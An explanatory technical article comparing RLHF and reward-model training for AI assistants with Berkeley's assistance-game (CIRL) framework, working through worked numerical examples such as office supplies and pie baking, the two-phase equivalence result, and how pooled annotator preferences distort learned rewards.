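# Why AI assistants came to be trained with reward models and RLHF, not as players of assistance games

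## Reward models, RLHF and assistance games defined

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a neural network that writes text, that a company has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. This further training needs a measure of how good an answer is, and nobody knows how to write one as a formula. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the company then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a different design, the assistance game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In an assistance game, the assistant starts without knowing what the person wants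 and learns this as part of helping.

### Policies and reward functions

Both designs use terms from reinforcement learning, which can be illustrated with a household robot that makes its owner a hot drink every morning. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as an empty kettle, two cups on the counter and the owner still in the shower. The robot has a set of possible actions. Its policy is the rule that picks an action given what it has observed so far, or gives a probability to each action if the rule involves chance. A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action, say 1 for a hot coffee on the table by seven, 0 for no coffee and −5 for scalding someone. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward. Rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between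 0 and 1. When the robot can see the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

The reward reflects what the owner wants, and the robot need not want the same things. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the Berkeley paper that set out the assistance game, also uses coffee as an example. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee itself. Its reward should go up when its owner has some.

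For a few tasks, anyone can write the reward function by hand. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. Morning drinks are harder, because someone has to decide how much lukewarm coffee is worth and whether it is worth the same on a day when the owner has a migraine. For answers to arbitrary questions, writing the function by hand is hopeless. Van Roy illustrates the danger of getting it wrong with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold was a badly misspecified reward function.

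For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the response y. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. A finer-grained version, used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the prompt plus the response so far as the state. Many RLHF methods simplify further by treating prompts as independent of one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The episode ends once the model has responded to a prompt and received a reward, so these methods don't consider what the user would have said next.

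### The RLHF pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model has absorbed many facts but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gave George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant breeding and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and related training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

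The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the network trains to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this and the later labeling for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper whose three-step recipe became standard. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches the model to follow instructions and use the right format, but it is expensive because somebody has to write every example. For qualities like tact or tone, there is also no single correct response to copy. The rest of the pipeline relies on the fact that people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one.

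Annotators, the people paid to judge outputs, see a prompt with several responses from the model and rank the responses. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine responses at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The judgments are noisy, and two annotators in that project agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

To get from noisy verdicts to numbers, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

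P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparisons can't determine where zero is on the reward scale. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the data also don't show whether a good poem is worth more than a good recipe.

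The reward model is the network that supplies these scores. Engineers usually build it from the language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). For each comparison between a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, training aims to minimize −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). This quantity is low when the reward model gave a high probability to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is about 0.31 when the annotator chose A and about 1.31 when the annotator chose B, and in the second case the update pulls the two scores together. When Ouyang and colleagues tested such reward models, the models predicted the preferences of the annotators they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of new annotators about 70% of the time. The annotators disagreed among themselves often enough that there was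 not much room to do better.

What remains is policy optimization. The reward model stays fixed, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

The E stands for an average over prompts x from the training collection and over the responses y that the current policy π gives to them. The reference policy πref is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which this stage started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have drifted from πref's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over π's own responses. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a β of 0.05 in most of its runs, so a response that π makes ten times as likely as πref does loses about 0.12 points of reward.

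The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates human preferences. Without it, a policy will drift toward responses that the reward model rates highly but people would not, which researchers call over-optimization. A better reward model needs a smaller penalty, and the same researchers could cut β to 0.0325 with larger reward models of 70 billion parameters. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model scored the responses.

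The annotators who made these judgments had not written most of the prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues asked them to try to infer what the writer had meant, and acknowledged that the annotators might guess wrong. The function r therefore represents the average preferences of a few dozen contractors working from written instructions. Users who later type questions generally had no part in it.

RLHF in this strict sense is now one stage among several. Lambert describes present-day "post-training" (all training after pretraining) as a mix of supervised fine-tuning, the preference training described above, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

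### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their game for two players, a human H and a robot R, here the person and the assistant. It has a set of states, as before, but now each player has a set of actions, and a transition rule gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions. The new element is θ, the reward parameters, which specify what this particular person wants. In the kitchen, θ might take two values, coffee and tea. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. The reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ) gives a number that depends on the state s, the person's action aH, the assistant's action aR and θ. Both players receive that same number. The definition also includes a prior, which is a probability distribution over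 starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and θ, the person's wants, from the prior. Only the person sees θ, though both players know the prior. At each step, the person and the assistant see the current state and choose their actions. Both then earn the reward R and see each other's action, and the world moves to its next state. θ stays the same throughout. The assistant's policy πR maps the full history of states and actions up to the present to an action. The person's policy πH maps that history and θ to an action. The history excludes rewards because the assistant could otherwise work out θ from the rewards it received, leaving little to infer from the person.

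The game gives no extra reward for asking or explaining. Both behaviors can still arise because the person and the assistant share a reward, so each gets more when the assistant understands what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this a key property of the definition.

The game can be very small. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with one exchange per round, in which the person's policy maps θ to an action and the assistant's policy maps that action to one of its own. An example from the 2016 paper has the same structure and is simple enough to work through by hand.

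A person and a robot make office supplies. A parameter θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person values paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Every value of θ is equally likely at the start. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose the person makes whatever is worth most on that first turn, which is two staples when θ is below one half, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only when it is exactly one half. A robot that knows this and sees two staples can conclude that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes the staples. This is a best response to the person's policy. If J(πH, πR) is the expected discounted reward that the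 person and robot share, a best response to the human policy πH is any robot policy πR that maximizes J while πH stays fixed.

In the same exchange, a person with θ = 0.49 has almost no preference between the two items. If this person makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, the first turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot takes the choice as a sign of indifference and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, so giving up 0.02 on the first turn leaves the person better off. In the best equilibrium of this game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot responds with 50 of each.

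That second arrangement is an optimal joint pair, meaning the two policies that together make J as large as possible, with neither held fixed. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3. But the example proves that an assistant can respond perfectly to people acting as if on their own and still be part of a suboptimal pair. People who know that an attentive assistant is watching have reason to act differently than they would on their own.

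To play an optimal joint pair, the two players would have to agree on their policies before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is infeasible because nobody can program the human. The optimal pair is still useful as a benchmark. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their learning algorithms by "assistance regret", the gap between what the two players earned over many rounds and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. It is more common to adopt a human model, an assumed or learned account of how a person with given wants will act, and look for a best response to it, as Laidlaw and colleagues do when they train their assistant.

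### Hidden states and beliefs

Once the human policy is fixed, the assistant can treat the person as part of the environment. The owner follows a rule, as the kettle does, but the owner's rule depends on θ. We can therefore include θ in the state, which becomes the pair (s, θ), and the assistant can see only s. A sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. If the kitchen has ten visible states and the owner might want either of two drinks, the POMDP has twenty states.

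An assistant that cannot see θ can still hold a belief about it, meaning a probability distribution over its possible values. This belief starts as the prior. Each time the person acts, the assistant updates it using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by πH(aH | s, θ), the probability that a person with those wants would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

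Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability each to the owner wanting coffee and wanting tea. An owner who wants coffee reaches toward the grinder 80% of the time, and one who wants tea does so 20% of the time, perhaps to get the teapot behind it. When the robot sees the reach, its belief that the owner wants coffee rises to 80%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 94%. Both drinks need hot water, so a good policy is to fill the kettle at once and wait to grind the beans until the robot is more certain. The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the robot's model of the owner. If tea drinkers in this household reach toward the grinder as often as coffee drinkers do, the reach is not evidence for either drink, and the robot's belief in coffee rises to 80% when it should stay at 50%.

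Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which both players' actions depend only on the current state and the assistant's belief (together with θ, in the person's case). The policies therefore don't need to take account of the full history, which grows with every step. The proof uses a different POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players can see and gives each of them a rule for choosing the next move. Because θ is the only private information in the game, the coordinator's problem has no more hidden states than there are pairs (s, θ), which makes it exponentially easier than a general problem with two players who see different things. Solving it still took a great deal of computation at any realistic size.

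In RLHF, learning what is wanted ends before acting begins, while in an assistance game one policy does both throughout. During optimization, the RLHF policy takes the reward model's function r as given, just as a chess program takes it as given that checkmate wins. The assistant in an assistance game is uncertain about θ, and everything the person does is evidence about it. Van Roy remarks that Midas might have fared well with a genie that knew it was uncertain about his wishes and asked whether he really meant food as well.

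The reward model supplies the scores used to train the policy, but it is not always trained first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, separates the "What?" of a task from the "How?" as RLHF does, but trains the reward model and the policy at the same time, with the user giving feedback throughout. Ouyang and colleagues note that their last two steps can be repeated, using new comparisons of the latest policy's responses to train a new reward model, though most of their comparison data came from the supervised models. In both arrangements, someone else gathers the judgments, and the policy does not choose its actions to learn more about the reward.

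The sentence also describes how a system is trained, which is separate from what the trained system does. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on assistance games as a doctoral student at Berkeley, insisted on this distinction in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. He said that a system built on the separated plan has one module that works out what people want and another that carries it out, while assistance merges the two. Human feedback, he said, is a way of training that could produce either sort of system. A language model trained with RLHF may well ask its user which drink they would like, if annotators preferred responses that ask.

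## Is RLHF a limiting case of an assistance game?

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but in both, the machine has to infer what a person wants from what the person does. RLHF might be an assistance game in which the person acts only at the beginning and the assistant acts only afterwards. The paper that introduced assistance games includes a game with almost exactly these rules.

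### Learning first, acting second

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split this game into two phases. In the learning phase, the person and the robot take turns, and the robot can learn about θ from what the person does. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. In their example, which is about the smallest game of this kind, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

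The deployment phase is easier to analyze. Suppose the robot knows that this person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. Every θ was equally likely at the start, so after seeing two staples, the robot believes θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the robot should act as if it knew that θ was 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

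The theorem holds because the robot learns nothing more about θ during deployment. Any plan it picks will unfold the same way whether θ is 0.05 or 0.3. The plan's expected reward is therefore the average of what it would earn under each possible θ, which equals what it would earn under the average reward function. (In this example, that is also the reward function for the average θ, because the reward is linear in θ.) Once the robot has stopped learning, it can replace its belief about θ with a single reward function without losing any expected reward. A company does much the same thing when it stops collecting judgments and optimizes a policy against one fixed reward function.

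In the learning phase, an "expert" makes whatever is worth most on the first turn. Theorem 3 shows that this is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot that expects an expert. For example, the person with θ = 0.49 did better by making one of each. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Making staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal when θ is 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92.

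Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function from behavior it assumes is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that this method is the robot's best response to an expert in the two-phase game. RLHF could likewise be a best response to a person who compares outputs instead of producing them.

### The equivalence result

Rohin Shah and colleagues generalized the connection in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah explained on TalkRL. In their definition of reward learning, one system interacts with a person, forms a guess about the reward function, and passes that guess to a second system, which acts to maximize the expected reward. The guess may be a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions. They showed that "two-phase communicative assistance" is equivalent to reward learning.

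"Two-phase" has the same meaning as above. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, follow Shah in defining a game as "communicative" if the person's actions serve only as messages and have no effect on how the world moves from one state to the next. The office-supplies game isn't communicative because the person's two staples are real, but it would be if the person only pointed at a picture of staples.

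When both conditions hold, the translation works in either direction. The learning phase of such a game can produce only a belief about θ, and Theorem 2 establishes how the assistant should act on it, so the game's solution is a reward learner. Conversely, we can write any reward learner as a game by treating its questions and the person's answers as moves in the first phase and everything it does later as moves in the second. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* describes a tension at the core of the problem, between actions that inform the assistant and actions that are useful in themselves. The restriction to messages removes this tension, because pointing at a picture, for example, uses up no staples.

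Turner and colleagues also supply a way to make the word "limiting" exact. In their game the assistant starts acting before it knows the reward function, and the person reveals the function later. One of their examples is an empty restaurant, where the kitchen can prepare before anyone orders. Suppose that at each step there is a fixed probability p that the order comes in. Until it does, the best policy is the one that would be optimal if each state s earned

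(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ in place of γ. E stands for an average over the reward functions that the assistant considers possible. V*(s) is the most discounted reward that it could earn from s once it knew the right one. The second term gives credit for being ready for many different orders, for instance by chopping onions. As p shrinks to 0, that term disappears and the discount factor returns to γ, leaving only the average reward, as in Theorem 2.

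RLHF optimizes a policy as though p were 0. The objective makes no allowance for anyone revealing more about their wants later.

### Finding the players

The simplest way to map RLHF onto the two-phase game is to make the annotator the person.

| Two-phase game | RLHF |
|---|---|
| The person, H | An annotator |
| H's actions | Choosing between responses |
| The robot's actions while learning | Writing the responses to compare |
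| θ | Whatever determines which responses the annotator prefers |
| End of the learning phase | Engineers freeze the reward model |
| The robot's actions in deployment | Writing one response to a prompt |
| End of the game | The response is complete |

Policy optimization is the computation engineers use before deployment to work out what the assistant should do once deployed. It isn't a phase of the game, so the table omits it.

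Comparisons fit the game well because they are communicative. An annotator's verdict has no effect on the world beyond what engineers learn from it. The robot's role in the learning phase fits less well. A player in the game would choose its moves partly for what they would reveal, whereas in RLHF engineers decide what to collect, usually demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. RLHF may lose little by this. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) let a robot request whichever type of feedback it expected to be most informative. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning, which is the order the standard pipeline follows.

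The mapping gets more complicated when a company repeats the cycle with new comparisons. Shah and colleagues considered a version, which they called interactive reward learning, that alternates between, say, ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting. They included it because people often suggested it as a fix. Shah said on TalkRL that it doesn't work. The learning and acting modules still don't communicate, so the assistant can't plan around what it is about to learn.

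A more serious restriction is that the deployment phase lasts for a single move, because annotators usually judge one response at a time, even when it comes at the end of a long conversation. The user's reply would be good evidence about θ, but it comes after the game has ended. It starts a new game, with the earlier messages included in the prompt and the reward function unchanged.

### Annotators are not users

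In an assistance game, the robot learns from the person it helps, whereas in RLHF the model learns from annotators and helps users. The annotators work from a company's instructions, so the θ they reveal is partly the company's. Jeon and colleagues warn that the relationship between designers' objectives and those of end users is unclear. They think that taking control away from designers by adapting to users might be desirable in a home robot but not in a self-driving car.

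Another way to set up the game puts the user back in it. Let H be the user, who knows what they want and acts by writing a prompt. The assistant responds and the game ends. The assistant's best response to a prompt x is then the answer with the highest average reward over everything that people who write x might want. If someone asks for the top speed of a jaguar, they may mean the animal or the car, and the best answer depends on how likely each is and how annoying the wrong one would be.

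In RLHF, the annotators estimate that average. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to infer what the writer of each prompt had meant. On this reading, annotators do the assistant's belief updating in advance, rather than acting as players, and the reward model stores the results. This is probably the most favorable reading of RLHF, but it holds only if annotators guess well what strangers meant and the reward model averages their guesses, which it often does not do.

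### Many people, one reward function

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's inputs. The annotator's identity is an obvious case, since engineers pool everyone's comparisons. In their example, a company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students.

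Suppose that mentioning the grant leaves 80 out of every 100 customers 1 point worse off and the other 20 customers 20 points better off, for an average gain of 3.2 points. A player that followed Theorem 2, and couldn't tell which kind of customer it had, would mention the grant. The reward model is trained only on comparisons, which don't record the points, and the mention loses 80% of them. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a score about 1.4 lower than for leaving the grant out, so the policy learns to leave it out.

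Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative. This matches a well-known voting rule. It tends to give strong feelings less weight than an average of rewards would, which isn't what Theorem 2 requires. That isn't always a fault, and the researchers point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

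The two rankings agree if people's disagreements behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Otherwise they can differ, and no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, however many comparisons it has. An assistance game has the same problem if its player is restricted to comparisons. The player would have to rely on its prior to judge how strongly different people feel, and if the prior were wrong, its estimate of the average would be wrong too.

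There is evidence of the effect in real training data. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, judged half of the comparisons by how helpful and honest the responses were and the other half by how harmless they were. The reward model's inputs don't include which standard the annotators used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. However, the model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt. The researchers conclude that merging two conflicting standards into one reward is one cause of jailbreaks.

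Pooling also undermines the premise that the players share a reward. Suppose an annotator likes response A best, thinks B nearly as good and strongly dislikes C. If B is the main rival to A, the annotator can help A by voting for C over B, which lowers B's Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the two-player game the person has no such incentive, since misleading the robot would lower the person's own reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work games in which several people want different things.

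### Reporters and teachers

An assistance game also needs a human policy for the assistant to respond to, and in RLHF this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues show what the formula assumes by treating it as a case of "reward-rational choice". They model many kinds of behavior as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(k · r(c)). Here r(c) is the reward of what the option leads to, and k measures how reliably the person picks better options. At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and when k is very large they almost never err. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have done nothing, so their choice is between the robot stopping and carrying on. An annotator's options are the two responses on the screen. The probability of choosing A is then σ(k(r(A) − r(B))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula when k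 is 1.

RLHF thus assumes that annotators know what they want and report it with some noise. The noise depends only on the gap in reward, so annotators should be as likely to catch a mistake that takes an hour to find as a glaring one that matters equally. The same k applies to every annotator. Chan and colleagues warned in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) that models of this sort can fail when people are still learning what they want. The 2016 assistance game has a similar weakness, because the person in it knows θ fully from the start.

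These imagined annotators also don't choose their answers to teach the reward model. Suppose A is only slightly better than B. If an annotator picks A every time, the reward model will learn a very large gap, because under the formula, small gaps produce frequent errors. To convey how small the difference is, the annotator would have to pick B nearly half the time. This is like making one staple and one paperclip at θ = 0.49, where a slightly wrong choice gives the robot a better idea of what the person wants.

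Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much teaching can help. A person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot acted alone for the second half. A simulated expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, while a simulated teacher visited both good areas, which gave the robot a much better picture of the reward function. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure. It worked best when the robot modeled the person as somewhat unreliable, because a robot that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that would produce the same perfect path.

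Asking annotators to teach would be risky unless engineers also changed how they interpret the answers. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a game in which a person uses actions purely as a code to a robot. The two can learn as well as is possible in principle, but they can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions by a different rule. Teaching is also harder because people usually supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when, as *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out, they are least certain what information would help.

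### One estimate in place of a belief

A player in an assistance game has a belief about θ, while RLHF normally produces one reward function. By Theorem 2, this difference alone is harmless, because a robot that has finished learning needs only the average reward function. But RLHF instead uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the function that makes the observed choices most probable. Jeon and colleagues explain that researchers commonly settle for this estimate because a full Bayesian update over reward functions is often intractable.

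The office-supplies game shows how the two can differ. When an expert makes two staples, every θ below 0.5 explains the choice equally well, so a maximum-likelihood method could pick any of them. If it picked 0.48, 90 staples would seem worth 46.8 and 50 of each would seem worth 50, so the robot would make 50 of each. The average of the belief is 0.25, which makes 90 staples worth 67.5, so a robot using that average would make 90 staples. More evidence would usually bring the two estimates closer together, but a language model can write responses unlike any that annotators have compared, and there is still little evidence about those.

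RLHF partly makes up for this by penalizing the policy for drifting from the reference policy. Theorem 2 has no such penalty, and a player with an accurate belief would not need one. For an unfamiliar response, the reward averaged over that belief would stay close to what the prior suggests, so the response would not get a high score by accident.

Some engineers might also want to keep the belief over possible rewards because it would let a system act cautiously. Shah remarked on TalkRL that a reward learner could maximize, say, the fifth percentile of the possible rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried something similar with reward models that output a range of scores for each response, reflecting disagreement in the data. When one of these models ranked responses in the ordinary way, it preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the jailbreak prompts. Ranking by the bottom 1% of its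 range instead cut that to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But a player that maximizes expected reward would not have chosen this cautious rule.

### What the trained policy does

All of this concerns how companies train a system. Shah insisted on TalkRL that what the trained system does is a separate question. RLHF could produce a policy that acts as though it were in an assistance game.

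In an assistance game, the robot's policy maps the history so far to an action, just as a chatbot's policy maps the conversation so far to a response. Every chatbot trained with RLHF is therefore already playing some strategy in an assistance game with its user, though how good that strategy is remains an open question. The same network reads the user's messages and chooses the response, so inference and action don't need separate modules. If annotators reward responses that fit the person who wrote the prompt, training will favor a policy that picks up clues about that person.

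Training on single responses limits how closely RLHF can approximate an assistance game. A response whose benefit comes three messages later earns a high score only if the annotator foresees that benefit, whereas a player in a longer assistance game would get the reward when it came. Shah also argued only about what is possible, and he offered no experiment to show which kind of system RLHF tends to produce. He still thinks that AI systems should reason as assistance games suggest, with learning and acting combined.

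### The sense in which the claim holds

An idealized version of RLHF is a limiting case of an assistance game. The same person must make the comparisons and use the assistant, and the comparisons must do nothing except convey information. The reward model must give the expected reward given all the comparisons, and the policy must maximize it without a penalty for drifting from the original model. The policy is then a best response, in a two-phase communicative game, to a person who reports preferences with Bradley–Terry noise and reveals nothing more afterward. This is the game of Turner and colleagues with p = 0 and the belief left by the comparisons as the initial belief. The assistant's policy is optimal only against that human policy, and a person who tried to teach the assistant might do better with one that expected to be taught.

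Actual RLHF only approximates this, and more data would remove only some of the differences. If the comparisons come from a single person whose choices follow the formula, the maximum-likelihood estimate should approach the average as the number of comparisons grows. But when many people want different things, the reward model can keep ranking responses in the wrong order no matter how many comparisons they make.

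## What is lost when learning stops before acting starts

In the idealized version of RLHF, the person reveals nothing more once the assistant begins to act. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) identifies three behaviors that this rules out. An assistant that keeps learning while it works can start a job before it has an answer that later steps depend on. It can ask only the questions whose answers affect what it will do. It can also learn what someone wants by watching them during the task it is helping with. Shah said on TalkRL that the underlying models were not new, and credited earlier work by Fern and colleagues as well as the Berkeley assistance game. The paper was meant to explain what made those models attractive.

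### Making the crust first

In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it first, ask Alice which filling she wants when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

To illustrate what this plan gains with invented numbers, suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 10 points and a wrong one is worth 2. Asking Alice a question subtracts 1 point because it annoys her, and putting off all the work until she is home subtracts 3 because dinner is late.

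| Plan | Expected value of pie | Cost of question | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake | 4.67 | 0 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Make the crust, then ask Alice | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A robot with separate modules can follow either of the first two plans, but not the last. Its learning module can talk to Alice but can't touch the flour. It passes on only a belief about θ, here a one-in-three chance for each filling, and the control module then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under that belief. The control module can't ask Alice which pie she wants, and it doesn't expect to see anything that would tell it. Every plan it can consider therefore uses the same filling whatever Alice wants, and earns at most 4.67, so it would gain nothing by waiting for her to come home. The plan that earns 9 ends with "put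 in whichever filling Alice names", and Shah said that reward learning cannot express a plan like that.

Engineers could fix this by letting the control module ask the question and update its belief based on the answer. But the control module would then plan around what it could learn, as a player in an assistance game does, and the separate learning module would be unnecessary.

With these numbers, separating learning from acting loses 3 points, exactly the penalty for the delay. If waiting carried no penalty, a robot that asked before starting would also get 9. If the penalty were more than 4.33, the separated robot would do better to guess, so it never loses more than 4.33. The loss also depends on how much work the possible goals share. If each filling needed its own crust, the robot could do little before Alice came home, and combining learning with acting would help much less.

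### Taking turns

Interactive reward learning, which alternates between the learning and control modules, recovers some of what is lost, because the control module starts each turn with a belief updated by the learning module.

In the pie example, though, Alice is still at the office during the first learning turn, so the robot learns nothing. The control module then plans as if its belief will never change, so it makes the crust, picks a filling and puts the pie in the oven. The robot can still get its 9 points by luck, if the control module's turn ends just after the crust is done and Alice is home for the next learning turn.

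Even lucky timing isn't always enough. Suppose the robot has flour for only one crust, and could make a spiced one that raises the value of an apple pie to 11 if Alice wants apple, but goes with no other filling. A control module that doesn't account for future information will choose the spiced crust, because an apple pie made with it is worth 5 on average, compared with 4.67 for a guess with the plain crust. Alice then comes home and the learning module asks her which pie she wants. A third of the time she wants apple, and the total is 10 after subtracting 1 for the question. Otherwise the robot has to make an apple pie she doesn't want, for a total of 1. The average is 4, lower than the 5 it would have been without the question. A robot that planned to ask would have made the plain crust and scored 9.

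This is the same mistake as setting p to 0 in Turner and colleagues' restaurant problem when the order is on its way. The control module assigns no value to keeping its options open, so the information may arrive too late to use. Shorter turns let the robot respond to new information sooner, but they don't make it plan ahead for information it hasn't yet received.

### Questions worth asking

In active reward learning, the robot chooses which questions to ask. Both approaches can do this, but Shah argued that a learner separated from control will tend to ask the wrong ones. He imagined a new household robot that starts by asking what time its owner likes to have dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what color they would paint the house, and then where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions bear on θ. A human helper wouldn't ask the last two because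 the answers are unlikely ever to matter, but the learning module can't screen out such questions without information about what the control module is likely to do.

A common way to choose questions is to pick the ones expected to provide the most information about the reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses this criterion for a system that repeatedly asks its designer to choose from a small set of candidate reward functions. The expected information is the system's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward function. The subtraction penalizes questions that the designer would answer more or less at random.

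This criterion doesn't depend on what the robot will do with the answer. If Alice always answers accurately, asking which of three equally likely pies she wants provides about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. Asking which of eight equally likely colors she would paint her house provides 3 bits, so the robot would ask about paint first. But the pie question raises the expected value of the pie from 4.67 to 10, a net gain of 4.33 after the 1-point penalty for asking. If the robot will never paint the house, it would only lose 1 point by asking about paint.

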